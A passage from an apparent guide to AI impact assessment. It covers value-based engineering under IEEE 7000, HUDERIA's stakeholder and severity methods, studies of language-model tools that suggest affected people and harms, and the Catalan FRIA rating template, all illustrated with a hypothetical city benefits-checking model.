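| Utilitarianism | Consequences for everyone | What good and bad effects could the system have on direct and indirect stakeholders if it were in wide use? | Families fall behind on rent, and the city recovers 900,000 euros |
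| Virtue ethics | People's character | Which virtues or vices could it encourage in the long run? | Caseworkers stop reading the 38,000 unflagged applications with care |
| Duty ethics | Principles that a person would want everyone to follow | Which of your own principles does it support or undermine? | "A public office pays what it owes on time" |

The virtue question is probably the least familiar. It is useful because character changes slowly and nobody files a complaint about it. The city would not normally record it as a harm if caseworkers became suspicious or stopped trusting their own judgement.

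Value-based engineering also requires a fourth question, from a philosophical or religious tradition of the place where people will use the system. If many residents of the city belonged to a faith that regards support for the poor as an obligation rather than a favour, the question might be whether the checks make applicants feel like beggars. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, IEEE 7000 encourages such a question where the local culture has an ethical orientation beyond the three theories. The standard's introduction does, however, require organisations to consider values relevant to the local culture.

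Participants name the value behind each answer, but they often miss other values involved. In a study of a telemedicine service, one participant wondered whether patients would lie to a doctor on video to get a quick sick note, and whether the service encouraged "such a lack of accountability". The participant named accountability, and a value expert, whom the standard calls a "Value Lead", added honesty. A Value Lead needs to know ethics well and understand enough about law and technology to work with the rest of the team.

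The expert then sorts the names into core values and value qualities. A core value is central to the particular system. A value quality is a way the core value appears in that system, or something that undermines it. Engineers already divide security this way, into confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the city, financial security might be a core value. Payment on time and advance notice of any delay would be qualities that support it, and an unexplained stop in payments would undermine it.

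People usually describe a value incompletely. Participants in the telemedicine study associated privacy with control over health data, data security and anonymity. They can't be expected to know data protection law, so the expert then uses legal sources to add qualities such as the right to move one's data to another service. Finally, the expert checks with the participants that the core values are the right ones, that none is missing, and that the qualities express what they meant.

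### A telemedicine start-up

In *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering*, Spiekermann-Hoff, Winkler and Bednar (2019) applied an early draft of the standard to an Austrian start-up that wanted patients to speak to one of its doctors by video. The doctor would make a first diagnosis, write prescriptions and sick notes, and refer patients to specialists. The company's selling point was a database of specialists whom other doctors had recommended.

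The business plan contained 12 values, among them efficiency, convenience, flexibility, better health, lower costs for insurers, privacy and security. Asking the three ethical questions then produced 253 positive and 214 negative value effects. Many of the negative ones concerned relationships. Doctors might recommend their friends, or envy colleagues with better ratings. Patients might become less willing to wait for care. Some benefits were also unexpected. A shy patient might find it easier to discuss a delicate problem on video, so the service could improve privacy as well as threaten it.

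Many people mentioned the same thing, so the 467 effects yielded 93 different values once the researchers had merged duplicates and made the names consistent. They grouped these around 14 core values, which took several days.

| Core value | What might support it | What might undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Assurance that the specialist is good | Diagnosis by a doctor the patient has never met in person |
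| Equality | Access for people who cannot travel | Exclusion of people who struggle with computers |
| Efficiency | Less time spent finding a specialist | Doctors overloaded with minor complaints |
| Privacy | Anonymous advice | Loss of control over health data |
| Honesty | Open records of how the service works | Patients who lie, doctors who recommend friends |
| Accuracy | Exchange of knowledge between doctors | No physical examination |
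| Knowledge | Cooperation between doctors | False information from patients |
| Comfort | Care without a journey | Growing worry about one's health |
| Reliability | Good recommendations | Errors in the data |
| Help | Care in remote regions | None listed |
| Fairness | None listed | Trivial calls that block patients in need |
| Patience | None listed | An expectation of instant care |
| Safety | Quick access to a doctor | None listed |
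| Empathy | None listed | Loss of personal contact |

The researchers chose these values mainly by counting how often people mentioned each one, although they had no fixed cut-off. Health came up more than any other value, but they gave it no group of its own because most of the other values contributed to it.

The number 14 therefore depends heavily on judgement. Another expert could have merged trust, honesty and reliability, or kept health separate. The groups also overlap, with the weaker relationship between doctor and patient appearing under trust, equality, accuracy and empathy. The grouping matters because the company's chief executive went on to rank the groups. It would matter little if they served only as an agenda for discussion.

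A larger problem is that none of the groups the researchers recommended consulting answered the questions. These were patients of different ages, people with chronic illnesses, doctors from towns and villages, doctors who distrusted video consultations, the medical association and insurers. Instead, master's students in Vienna, working mostly in pairs, imagined what these groups would say. Spiekermann-Hoff and colleagues state this plainly at the start, but *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* attributes the effects to "stakeholder representatives", which a reader could easily take to mean patients and doctors. The case shows that the questions help educated outsiders think of many possible effects, but not which ones patients and doctors would have mentioned.

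One of the students' warnings was that the service needed lasting support from the medical profession. Doctors' associations did eventually decline to cooperate, and the company dropped the idea of ranking specialists.

### An experiment with 71 students

Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, compared the three ethical questions with a product roadmap, a common business tool for planning which features to add to a product and when. The participants were 71 master's students in information systems, including those from the telemedicine case. Twelve worked alone on an app for bicycle couriers, 24 worked alone on a smart teddy bear, and 35 worked in 18 teams on the telemedicine service, producing 54 sets of answers in total.

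The students first had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning and drew up a roadmap, considering technology, competitors and the presumed needs of users. Several weeks later, after six hours of teaching on the three ethical theories, they answered the ethical questions. To limit the effect of doing one task after the other, the researchers counted an idea only the first time a student or team mentioned it, so if a student put privacy in the roadmap, they did not count it again in that student's ethical answers.

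| Average per student or team | Product roadmap | Ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that concern a value | 5.39 | 17.78 |
| Possible harms or other adverse effects | 0 | 10.02 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.33 | 4.94 |
| Classes of value covered | 2.09 | 4.30 |
| Originality, from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The ethical questions produced more than three times as many value ideas as the roadmaps. The ratio ranged from about five for the courier app to about two and a half for the telemedicine service. Each idea was classed by whether it concerned individuals, society, technology, the economy, the environment, or some combination. Technical ideas, such as IT security, made up 62% of the value ideas in the roadmaps but only 5% of those from the ethical questions. Of the ideas from the ethical questions, 51% concerned individuals.

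The originality score measures how rare a student's ideas were. For each idea, the researchers calculated the share of participants who mentioned it. They averaged these shares for each student and subtracted the result from 1. If 80%, 60% and 10% of participants mentioned a student's three ideas, the average share would be 50% and the score would be 0.5. A score of 0.30 means that, on average, 70% of participants mentioned each of the student's ideas, and a score of 0.60 means that 40% did.

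These are large differences, and the method of counting makes the difference in value ideas look smaller than it was. With repeated ideas included, the ethical questions produced about 23 per student or team. But the two tasks differed in more than the use of ethical theory:

- The ethical questions came second in every case, when students had already spent weeks with the product. Bednar and Spiekermann advise caution about the statistical tests for this reason.
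- Students had six extra hours of teaching, which included how to use the theories to find values.
- The ethical task explicitly asked for harms and for the values behind them. The roadmap task asked for neither, and the researchers had to look for values implied in product features.
- Removing repeated ideas probably raises the originality score for the ethical task, because many of the obvious ideas had already appeared in the roadmaps.

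The result for harms, zero against ten, therefore mainly shows that people list harms when asked to. This is still useful to know if companies plan their products with roadmaps and never ask about harms. But the result gives no reason to think a team needs ethical theory. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the ethical questions, a plain request for benefits and harms, or a list of rights such as those in the EU Charter.

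The results for each theory give some indication of what such a test might find. The utilitarian question, which is close to a plain request for benefits and harms, produced 9.33 of the 17.78 new ideas, just over half. The virtue ethics question added 5.94 and the duty ethics question 2.50. The virtue question seems to make a distinct contribution, since it produced 44 of the 47 virtues that students identified across the three products. Students wondered, for example, whether a child with a constant digital companion would become less brave without it.

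The duty question did less to widen the search. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, which analyses the same students' answers, reports 295 value ideas from this question, but only about 135 were new. The rest repeated something that the student or team had already mentioned. Privacy came up in more than half of the duty analyses for every product, and Bednar and Spiekermann suspect that students sometimes repeated what everyone was talking about. Repetition can still be useful, because the duty question is also meant to pick out the most important of the values already found.

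The companion paper also compares the students' values with 11 themes other researchers had found in 84 policy documents on AI. The students covered all 11 for every product, except environmental sustainability for the telemedicine service and transparency for the teddy bear. The matching was rather generous. For instance, the paper counts "work capacities" under solidarity. Even so, the students seem to have found most of what a general list would have given them, along with effects specific to each product.

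Neither paper shows whether the ideas were any good. The researchers treated every value idea as potentially relevant and did not rate its usefulness. They also did not ask couriers, parents or patients whether they shared the concerns, or follow a product into use to see which effects occurred. Having 18 ideas instead of five helps an assessor only if the extra ones include something that matters. If the city's team listed 40 possible effects of the benefits model and 30 were far-fetched, the caseworkers might stop taking the exercise seriously.

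### HUDERIA's five steps

The Council of Europe includes consultation in HUDERIA as an optional stage, the stakeholder engagement process. It normally follows the context-based risk analysis, so assessors already have a provisional list of harms when they meet the people concerned. Its purpose is to improve their information about those people, and to test whether the harms and safeguards they have in mind are realistic. The Council of Europe describes five steps:

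1. **Analyse the stakeholders.** Assessors identify who may affect the system or be affected by it, and compare their interests, rights and vulnerabilities. They pay particular attention to people who face a higher risk than others, would suffer more from a harm, or have little influence over the system.
2. **Reflect on their own position.** Assessors consider how their background, education, income and workplace give them advantages or disadvantages, and how this affects their ability to understand other people's situation.
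3. **Set objectives.** They decide why they are consulting people and what they want to learn.
4. **Choose a method.** They take account of time, money, disabilities, language and access to the internet. Five criteria guide the choice: meaningful involvement, equality, empowerment, transparency and accountability.
5. **Carry out the consultation and document it.**

Reflecting on one's own position is the most unusual of these steps. Suppose three people from the city's finance department assess the benefits model. All have permanent jobs and savings, and none has ever claimed a benefit. They may consider a three-week delay short because they could easily wait that long for a refund. If they notice this, they can bring in someone who has lived from one payment to the next. The Council also suggests involving outside experts, for example in human rights law. But a team could write down the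 limits of its perspective and still consult the same people.

The method can also affect who takes part. An online survey would exclude applicants without internet access. A meeting at the benefits office might attract more of them, but people who depend on the office may be afraid to criticise it. The city could ask a charity to hold the interviews, pay for interpreters and travel, and pass on the answers without names.

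The Council of Europe calls the process illustrative and leaves the final design to authorities or project teams. It planned to add detailed questions and examples of methods during 2026. HUDERIA has no equivalent of IEEE 7000's three ethical questions or its sorting into core values, so a team could use HUDERIA's five steps to organise a consultation and IEEE 7000 to conduct it.

The two approaches differ over whether assessors should look at a list of values first. Spiekermann and Winkler want to keep lists out of the early stage because they may steer people towards familiar values. Their evidence is a student project on a system that would track older customers inside a fashion shop. Students who had read a list of principles named privacy as the main issue. Another group, who visited the shop and talked to customers instead of reading the list, concluded that helpfulness was the most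 important value. Many customers seemed willing to share their location in return for quick service. The example is suggestive, but only the second group visited the shop, and the visit may have mattered more than the list. A sensible compromise is to ask open questions first and then use a list to look for gaps.

### Who decides what goes on the list

Open questions avoid the limits of a fixed list, but they give influence to whoever takes part and whoever sorts the answers. Counting mentions is the simplest way to choose core values, but it favours common concerns. If the city interviews 30 applicants, 24 might mention late payments and 15 privacy. One woman might say that the city sent a letter about a previous check to the flat she had left to escape a violent partner. A count would rank her safety last, though it may be the most serious concern anyone raised.

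*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* acknowledges that frequently mentioned values can overshadow more essential ones. It recommends that value experts trust their own judgement of what is central, then confirm the result with the stakeholders. This would probably keep the woman's concern from being overlooked, but it also lets one person promote or drop a value regardless of how many people mentioned it. Since the expert usually works for the organisation or is paid by it, awkward values may disappear into broad groups. For example, "being treated like a thief" might become a quality of "good communication", and the city would then rewrite its letters without questioning the checks.

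How worrying this is depends partly on what values are. Value-based engineering follows the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values exist independently of anyone's opinion. If so, a trained expert may see more clearly than others what a remark is about. Someone who thinks that people create values, or that they legitimately disagree about them, will see the expert's interpretation as one more opinion. The safeguards are useful on either view. Two people can sort the answers independently and compare results, as in the telemedicine case. The method also calls for a register of who took part, how the values were grouped and where people disagreed, so that an outsider could trace how the remark about the thief was handled.

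All three theories come from Western philosophy, although the standard is meant for use worldwide. Spiekermann and Winkler reply that other traditions share the basic ideas. Confucian ethics has the *junzi*, a person of exemplary character, and Buddhism has *sīla*, or right conduct. They also argue that every culture has duties it values, and that people will draw on their own when they answer the questions. This defence is reasonable, but there is little evidence on how the questions work in other cultures. The telemedicine study left out the fourth question, on local tradition. The students in the experiment came from many countries, but all attended the same university and learned the same three theories.

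The students' answers also had gaps, which may come from the theories, the instructions or the students. Only about 1% of the value ideas concerned the environment, even though a smart toy uses electricity and becomes waste. Ideas about individuals outnumbered those about society by almost five to one. Bednar and Spiekermann suggest repeating the exercise in a more collectivist culture or with a different philosophical tradition. A list that includes the environment, such as HUDERIA's or IEEE 7010's, is an easy way to fill the first gap.

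The hardest problem is finding people who can speak for those affected. Representatives of charities and associations are easier to reach than individual applicants and often know more about the rules. But a charity that works with families may know little about single men, and its director may want to stay on good terms with the city. Inviting applicants at random doesn't solve the problem either, because only 3.5% of applications would be correct and still paid late. If each person submits one application and the city invites 20 applicants at random, the chance that none of them will experience such a delay is 0.965 to the power of 20, or about 49%.

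The city would do better to find and interview people whose payments were late after earlier spot checks, and to continue until new interviews add little information. This takes time, and the people with the most to lose may be the least willing to talk to the city. A team under pressure will be tempted to imagine their answers, as the students did, or to have a language model suggest them.

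## Using language models to suggest affected people and values

A language model can write a first list of affected people and possible harms within minutes, while interviews take weeks. Most tools built for this purpose divide the work in a similar way:

1. A person describes the AI system. The city might write that its model picks out benefit applications for a manual check, which delays their payment.
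2. The language model proposes uses, including misuses. A caseworker might, for example, treat every flag as a suspicion of fraud.
3. For each use, it lists direct and indirect stakeholders.
4. For each stakeholder, it writes possible harms and, in some tools, benefits.
5. A person accepts, edits or rejects each suggestion and adds what is missing.

The first step matters a great deal because the language model can only guess at the delay if the city forgets to mention it. The model also usually lists harms rather than values, so someone still has to work out that "the family pays its rent late" concerns financial security.

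### AHA! and Farsight

*AHA!* ("Anticipating Harms of AI"; Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) was an early tool of this kind. It uses a grid with stakeholders as rows and 16 kinds of failure as columns. The columns combine four distinctions, including whether the system raises a false alarm or misses something, and whether it does so once or repeatedly. Each cell holds a short scenario that is written as if the reader were that stakeholder and ends with "you may be harmed because". A language model or a person completes the sentence.

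The grid helps assessors consider combinations they might otherwise skip. In the city's case, most people would think of the honest applicant whose payment is late, but fewer would think of an applicant whose error the model misses. If the city overpays her by 1,500 euros and notices a year later, she may have to repay money she has already spent.

Buçinca and colleagues tried the tool on five invented systems, for hiring, loans, social media moderation, monitoring staff emails and diagnosing disease. GPT-3 and 98 online crowd workers completed the scenarios, producing 4,113 answers, three from each source per scenario. The researchers judged 7% of the answers not meaningful, and nearly two thirds of those came from the crowd workers.

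They sorted the harms into more than 50 kinds and counted how many kinds each source listed per stakeholder. For the loan system, the averages were 9.0 for the crowd, 10.3 for GPT-3 and 13.7 for both together. The combined list drew on six answers per scenario instead of three, so three more crowd workers might have added some of the same harms. Still, GPT-3 wrote more about poor service and lost money or opportunities, and the crowd more about damaged reputations and stereotypes.

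Nine specialists in responsible AI then reviewed the results. All of them found sensible harms they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the stress on content moderators. Several worried, however, that the tool replaced the work of thinking up harms with that of reviewing them. If the city listed ten stakeholder groups, the full grid would have 160 cells and, with six answers each, 960 suggestions, which would take a reviewer 16 hours at one minute per suggestion.

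AHA! also covers only harms from failures, so it would probably miss the loss of caseworkers' phone calls when the city's model works as planned. A later tool, described in *ECHO* (2025), keeps the grid but has a similar limit because its columns are types of bias.

Farsight is for people who build applications by writing instructions for a language model. It shows them news reports about related AI incidents, then a tree that branches from uses to stakeholders to harms. Users can edit or delete any branch. Farsight is designed to work with different language models.

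In *Farsight* (2024), 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers, listed harms for several applications. They worked first without help, then with Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide that included 20 categories of harm, and then without help again. Those who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on average in the final task than at the start, compared with 3.0 more for the simpler version and 0.1 fewer for the guide. Because they no longer had the tool in the final task, people seem to have learned something from it. They thought more about particular uses and about indirect stakeholders.

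Seven raters scored 989 harms and rated the extra ones no more or less likely or severe than the others. But the raters hardly agreed (kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so their ratings could easily hide a real difference in quality.

### Comparisons with human teams

A more recent experiment tested whether a language model helps a group that is already discussing a system. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 people in England in mid-2025. Half the teams had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Six teams assessed a companion chatbot and four assessed a system that helps allocate donor kidneys. People outside the workshops who worked in law or AI engineering rated every idea.

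| Risks | Chatbot, with GPT-4.1 | Chatbot, without | Kidneys, with GPT-4.1 | Kidneys, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Plausibility (1 to 5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Specific to this use (1 to 3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Novelty (1 to 3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

For the chatbot, the assisted teams listed more risks, and raters found these somewhat more plausible and severe. The assisted teams also listed 68 benefits, compared with 29 from the unassisted teams, which is useful because lists of rights tend to leave benefits out. For the kidney system, the assisted teams' risks were significantly better only in being more specific to that use. Govers and colleagues suggest that a team needs to know a field well to build on the model's suggestions.

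These results come from very few teams. For the chatbot, three teams used the assistant and three worked without it, and for the kidney system there were two of each. One talkative team could change the counts. The raters were also not chosen for knowledge of transplants, so they may have undervalued a risk that a kidney patient would consider serious.

The experiment measured how much a model helps a team, so it provides little evidence about lists that a model writes alone. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from GPT-4.1. Participants mostly wanted to think of their own ideas first and turned to the assistant when they were stuck or short of time. One participant noticed that the team became less critical of the assistant's suggestions under time pressure. Govers and colleagues also observed that the risks people identified themselves more often concerned long-term effects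 on society, while the model's were mostly about what the technology could or could not do.

*The Ethical Requirements Stack* (Agbese, Rousi and Abrahamsson, 2026) compares ethical requirements for a fitness app, such as letting users delete their data, written by ten researchers and by ChatGPT. The researchers wrote 249 requirements and ChatGPT wrote 620. ChatGPT covered every theme on the cards that guided the exercise and wrote the most requirements on privacy. The researchers concentrated on communication and omitted stakeholder analysis. ChatGPT also wrote little on stakeholder analysis, and sometimes treated it as a principle instead of an instruction to find out whom the app affects.

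The totals mean little by themselves, because a language model can always write more requirements. ChatGPT also worked partly from the researchers' own notes, so the lists were not independent, and nobody outside the project rated them. The shared gap is more interesting, because combining the lists will not help if neither the team nor the model asks who is affected.

Another test shows how much a model's answers can vary. In *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks* (2025), ChatGPT listed the stakeholders of a space mission 25 times. It identified about seven correct stakeholders per attempt, but not always the same ones. The crew and the regulators appeared in about half of the lists. Environmental factors never appeared, although the instructions said they could be stakeholders.

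Repeating the request helps identify stakeholders that the model sometimes omits, such as the crew. If a stakeholder has a 50% chance of appearing in each list, and the lists are independent, the chance that five lists all omit it is about 3%. Repetition won't identify a stakeholder that the model always omits, so a fixed list is still useful.

All of these studies used models well behind the best available in late 2026. A newer model may give better-informed answers about kidney transplants or include the environment, but these studies don't show whether it does. The city could test its model by asking about an older system whose effects on applicants are already known.

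### Familiar harms and wrong ones

Critics suspect that language models mostly repeat harms that everyone already knows. Govers and colleagues come closest to measuring this, and they found no significant difference in novelty between teams with and without GPT-4.1. Some tools deliberately rely on known harms. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* describes fine-tuning models, including the small Mistral-7B, on harms covered in the news in order to include effects that experts overlook. The models generated relevant and plausible harms, but they may miss harms to people whom journalists don't cover, such as most families who pay their rent late.

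RiskLens (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) searches 2,034 past incidents for those that resemble a new product. GPT-4o labels the product and each incident on eight features, such as the field of use and the main users. The tool scores each incident by how similar its description is to the product's and by how many labels match, with some features weighted more than others. It shows the five best matches, and a language model explains how something similar could happen again.

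A language model rated these matches better than those of a simpler method in 86.2% of comparisons, and people checked only a sample of the comparisons. GPT-4o had also supplied the ratings used to train the tool. The result may therefore partly reflect what language models rate as relevant.

The 21 people who tried RiskLens noticed important omissions, and their comments led Tang and colleagues to add 13 features to the original eight, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and local law. The original features described a product's users but not other people it might affect. In the city's case, they would have covered the caseworkers but not the applicants.

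Outright mistakes seem fairly uncommon. For *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), people checked a language model's descriptions of 138 uses of AI and judged 93% of the risks and 82% of the benefits correct. Agreement between the checkers was only fair for risks and moderate for benefits, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A risk judged correct can still be trivial. None of these studies followed a system into use to find out which of the listed harms occurred or which serious harms were missing.

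### Speaking for affected people

Some researchers also have language models play the stakeholders. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) describes networks of simulated stakeholders that pass ideas to each other. It warns that the simulated stakeholders may caricature marginalised groups, and leaves a comparison with workshops of vulnerable people to future work. None of the other studies above compared a model's list with one from people the system had affected either. AHA!'s crowd workers were at best a partial substitute, because only 15% of those who answered the question said an AI system had ever harmed them.

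Some evidence suggests that simulated people are a poor guide to real ones. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) challenges the assumption that they reproduce the attitudes of the groups they represent. *Synthetic social data* (2025) argues that they are most likely to misrepresent people who appear least in the training data, such as low-income people and linguistic minorities. Many of the city's applicants may belong to these groups.

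A language model may get a person's values only roughly right, even when it has their own words. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a model inferred people's values from casual conversations with them. Its results correlated moderately with the same people's answers to an established questionnaire, at 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. When participants saw both profiles without knowing the source, 75% preferred the one from the questionnaire. A model that knows only that someone is "a single mother on benefits" has much less information to infer values from.

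Better models might overcome this problem, but *Justice After Identity* (2026) raises an objection that does not depend on accuracy. It argues that a government cannot fulfil a duty to consult a community by using a model to predict what its members would say. Real participants can correct the government's account of their lives, dispute its priorities and later complain if it ignores them. A simulation gives the community none of this influence, even if it predicts every answer correctly.

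The objection is compatible with using a model to prepare the interviews. The model might suggest, for example, that people without a fixed address could miss a letter about a check. The city could then ask a homeless shelter whether this happens and what would help.

### Prefilling a rights assessment

Language models can also draft parts of a FRIA, the EU's rights assessment. *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment* (Zhang, Skoric and Sileno, 2024) presents AFRIA, an experimental tool that does this. It follows the general approach of AHA! but focuses on the rights affected, and adds severity, likelihood and possible safeguards.

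A simpler form of automation, which requires no language model, copies facts that an organisation has already recorded. Pandit and Rintamäki (2024), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, count 25 high-risk uses in the AI Act's list. EU law also requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for 22 of these and may require one for the other three. Much of the same information belongs in both the DPIA and the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Their companion paper, *Developing an Ontology for AI Act Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Rintamäki and Pandit, 2024), defines machine-readable fields for the FRIA so that software can transfer entries such as the duration and frequency of use.

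The city could fill in the six parts of its FRIA as follows:

| Part of the FRIA | What the city can copy | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Process | Purpose of the model and how it handles data | How a flag changes the caseworker's work |
| (b) Period and frequency | Duration and number of applications | Whether the city is likely to extend the model to other benefits |
| (c) People affected | Categories of people whose data the model processes | Who else is affected, such as landlords |
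| (d) Risks of harm | Risks from lost, altered or leaked data | What three weeks without money does to a family |
| (e) Human oversight | Which steps are automatic | Whether caseworkers have the time and authority to overrule a flag |
| (f) Measures if harm occurs | Security measures and existing procedures | Whether emergency payments would arrive in time |

Part (c) is easy to get wrong because data protection law covers people whose data an organisation processes, whereas the AI Act covers everyone the use is likely to affect. Rintamäki and Pandit noticed this mismatch and proposed a broader category that includes people subject to an AI system. In part (d), the usual data risks don't include the city's main problem, which is that the model can delay a correct payment even when it handles the applicant's data perfectly.

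Prefilling would prevent contradictions between the two documents, but it could also make the form look finished before anyone has thought about the right-hand column. It also isn't obvious who should do that thinking. In interviews for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), one privacy professional worried that assessing fundamental rights could mean "invading some other team's scope". Another thought the methods used for data protection risks would also work for other rights, as long as people with different perspectives discussed them together.

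## Rating how severe and how likely each impact is

Once the city has a list of impacts, it has to decide which to deal with first. A family might lose its home because a benefit came late. Another 1,400 payments will arrive three weeks late, and some honest applicants will resent being suspected. To rank these impacts, assessors rate how bad each one would be and how likely it is. Methods differ in how they divide up these two judgements and how they combine them.

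### The four variables in HUDERIA

In HUDERIA, the Council of Europe divides severity into scale, scope and reversibility, in line with the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and adds probability as a fourth factor. Other methods often call scale "gravity", reversibility "remediability" and probability "likelihood".

| Variable | What assessors estimate | The city's late payments |
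|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the consequences are for the people affected | Many households can wait or borrow, but a family without savings may miss its rent |
| Scope | How many people the impact reaches, and for how long | 1,400 applications a year, three weeks each |
| Reversibility | How far people can return to their earlier situation, and with how much effort | The city eventually pays the full benefit, but not the landlord's late fee |
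| Probability | How likely the impact is to occur | Some delays are almost certain |

Assessors estimate all four twice, first during the context-based risk analysis, to decide how much further work the system needs, and again in more detail after any consultation.

For scale, assessors consider whether some people's characteristics would make them suffer more, and who could face the most serious consequences. A single rating for "applicants" would hide these people. If nine in ten households whose benefits were late had savings, the average consequence would look mild, even though the tenth household might go without food. The Council therefore recommends rating each impact for each affected group. This takes a lot of work. With the seven areas of concern that HUDERIA lists for public benefits and only three groups of applicants, the city would need 84 ratings.

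Scope includes a group's exposure, which is the proportion of its members that the system harms. In an example from the Council that is close to the city's case, people of low socio-economic status may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits. Suppose 900 of the 1,400 late payments went to group A and 500 to group B. The delays would affect 4.7% of A's correct applications and 2.6% of B's, so the overall figure of 3.6% would understate A's exposure and overstate B's.

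Assessors also consider how impacts build up over time and in combination with other systems. An applicant who submits one correct application a year has a 3.6% chance of a delay each time. Over ten years, the risk of at least one delay would be about 31% if each year's chance were independent. But a model that flags someone once is likely to flag a similar application the next year, so delays would probably affect fewer people, some of them almost every year. The Council suggests considering whether similar systems operate alongside this one, and whether the system reinforces an older injustice. If the city's housing office used a similar model, for example, the same family could be waiting for two payments at once.

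How reversible a harm is depends on the person as well as the event. An applicant with a good credit record can cover a missed rent payment with a cheap loan, while one already in debt may not find a lender. A harm can also become harder to reverse over time. Three weeks of unpaid rent are easy to make up until the landlord ends the lease, so the city may need to act on this harm before others that look equally severe.

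Probability ratings can be based on figures, judgement or both. The city has a forecast of 1,400 delays, but for evictions it may have only the caseworkers' memories. Because two impacts can get the same rating on very different evidence, it helps to record the evidence next to the rating.

The Council lets authorities or project teams choose how to combine the four ratings. It mentions calculations, risk matrices (tables that combine two ratings) and rule-based procedures as options. It advises that any method for human rights should account for both grave harms to a few people and lesser harms to many. For democracy and the rule of law, it puts more emphasis on widespread and long-lasting effects.

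The original proposal for HUDERIA, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), was more definite because it added up the ratings to form an index. Mantelero criticises this index in his 2024 article and proposes a method that uses words instead.

### Mantelero's method and the Catalan model

Mantelero led the working group that turned his method into a template for the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT). *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) explains the template and applies it to systems in education, staff management, cancer treatment and care for older people. Mantelero's May 2026 note to applicants for EU research funding uses the same kinds of rating. According to Rijo, these ratings cover, for each right, how likely harm is, how many people are exposed to it, how serious the consequences are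 and how hard they are to repair.

The Catalan template defines four levels for each of these inputs:

| Level | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to overcome the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Harm is improbable or highly improbable | Few or very few of the people identified | Minor harm to the exercise of rights | People recover without trouble, as from lost time or irritation |
| Medium | Harm may occur | Some of them | Significant harm | People recover despite some difficulty, such as extra costs, fear or stress |
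| High | Harm has a high probability | Most of them | Serious harm | People recover with serious difficulty, as from economic loss or worsening health |
| Very high | Harm is highly probable | Almost all of them | Serious or even irreversible harm | People cannot recover, as from long-term illness or death |

There is no level for zero risk. The assessor then goes through four steps for each right:

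1. Combine probability and exposure into a level of likelihood.
2. Combine gravity and effort into a level of severity.
3. Combine likelihood and severity into the overall impact on that right.
4. Choose safeguards, and repeat the ratings to find the residual risk.

Each combination uses a table with four rows and four columns. The one for severity has these labels:

| | Gravity: low | Gravity: medium | Gravity: high | Gravity: very high |
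|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effort: low** | L | L/M | L/H | L/VH |
| **Effort: medium** | M/L | M | M/H | M/VH |
| **Effort: high** | H/L | H/M | H | H/VH |
| **Effort: very high** | VH/L | VH/M | VH/H | VH |

Two medium ratings give "M", for medium. Where the ratings differ, the label shows both, and the cell's colour shows the combined level. The likelihood table has the same layout, with exposure in the rows and probability in the columns. A final table combines likelihood and severity.

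Mantelero and colleagues chose a four-level scale partly to stop assessors from choosing the middle level when in doubt. In an interview with APDCAT, Mantelero explains that a scale of three or five levels would give them that option. Four levels also leave room to distinguish high risks from very high ones, which matters because the AI Act concentrates on high-risk systems.

The Catalan model counts the share of people affected towards likelihood, whereas HUDERIA counts the number of people towards severity. Mantelero and colleagues consider duration when they judge gravity, while HUDERIA places it under scope. A harm that reaches almost everyone but is easy to repair could therefore be quite severe under HUDERIA and have low severity in the Catalan model. Anyone comparing severity ratings from two assessments needs to know which method each one used.

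### Rating the city's late payments

The city might rate the effect of late payments on the right to social security as follows. Probability is high, since the city expects delays every year. Gravity is medium, because three weeks without money is a significant harm for most applicants but not a disaster. The effort to overcome the harm is also medium, because applicants face extra costs and stress.

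Exposure is harder to rate. Mantelero and colleagues measure it against the people whom the use of the system may affect rather than the whole population, but the template leaves it to the assessor to identify those people. The model processes every application, so the city could count all applicants and rate exposure as low, since only 3.5% of applications are correct and still paid late. But it could also argue that only flagged applicants risk a delay. Of the 2,000 flagged applications, 70% are correct, which fits "most of them", so exposure would be high.

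The other definitions also leave room for disagreement. A late fee on the rent is both an "extra cost", which makes effort medium, and an "economic loss", which makes effort high. The wording for high and very high probability is almost the same. The definition of gravity includes irreversible harm, and the rating for effort already covers how far people can recover, so a permanent harm can raise both ratings.

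Mantelero and colleagues don't expect the definitions to settle such questions. They say only experts can do the assessment. For probability, the experts should look at earlier cases, comparable situations and simulations. For severity, they should rely more on legal analysis, including how courts have treated similar harms. The people affected can help with both ratings.

In the Catalan project, an expert in the organisation, usually its data protection officer, first analysed the system. A specialist in rights assessment reviewed the result, experts from all the participating organisations discussed it, and the organisation's own experts checked it again. Mantelero and colleagues report that experienced people needed two or three meetings of three hours each for a first round, including safeguards and reassessment. That seems a reasonable amount of work for a city whose model will process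 40,000 applications a year.

### Safeguards and residual risk

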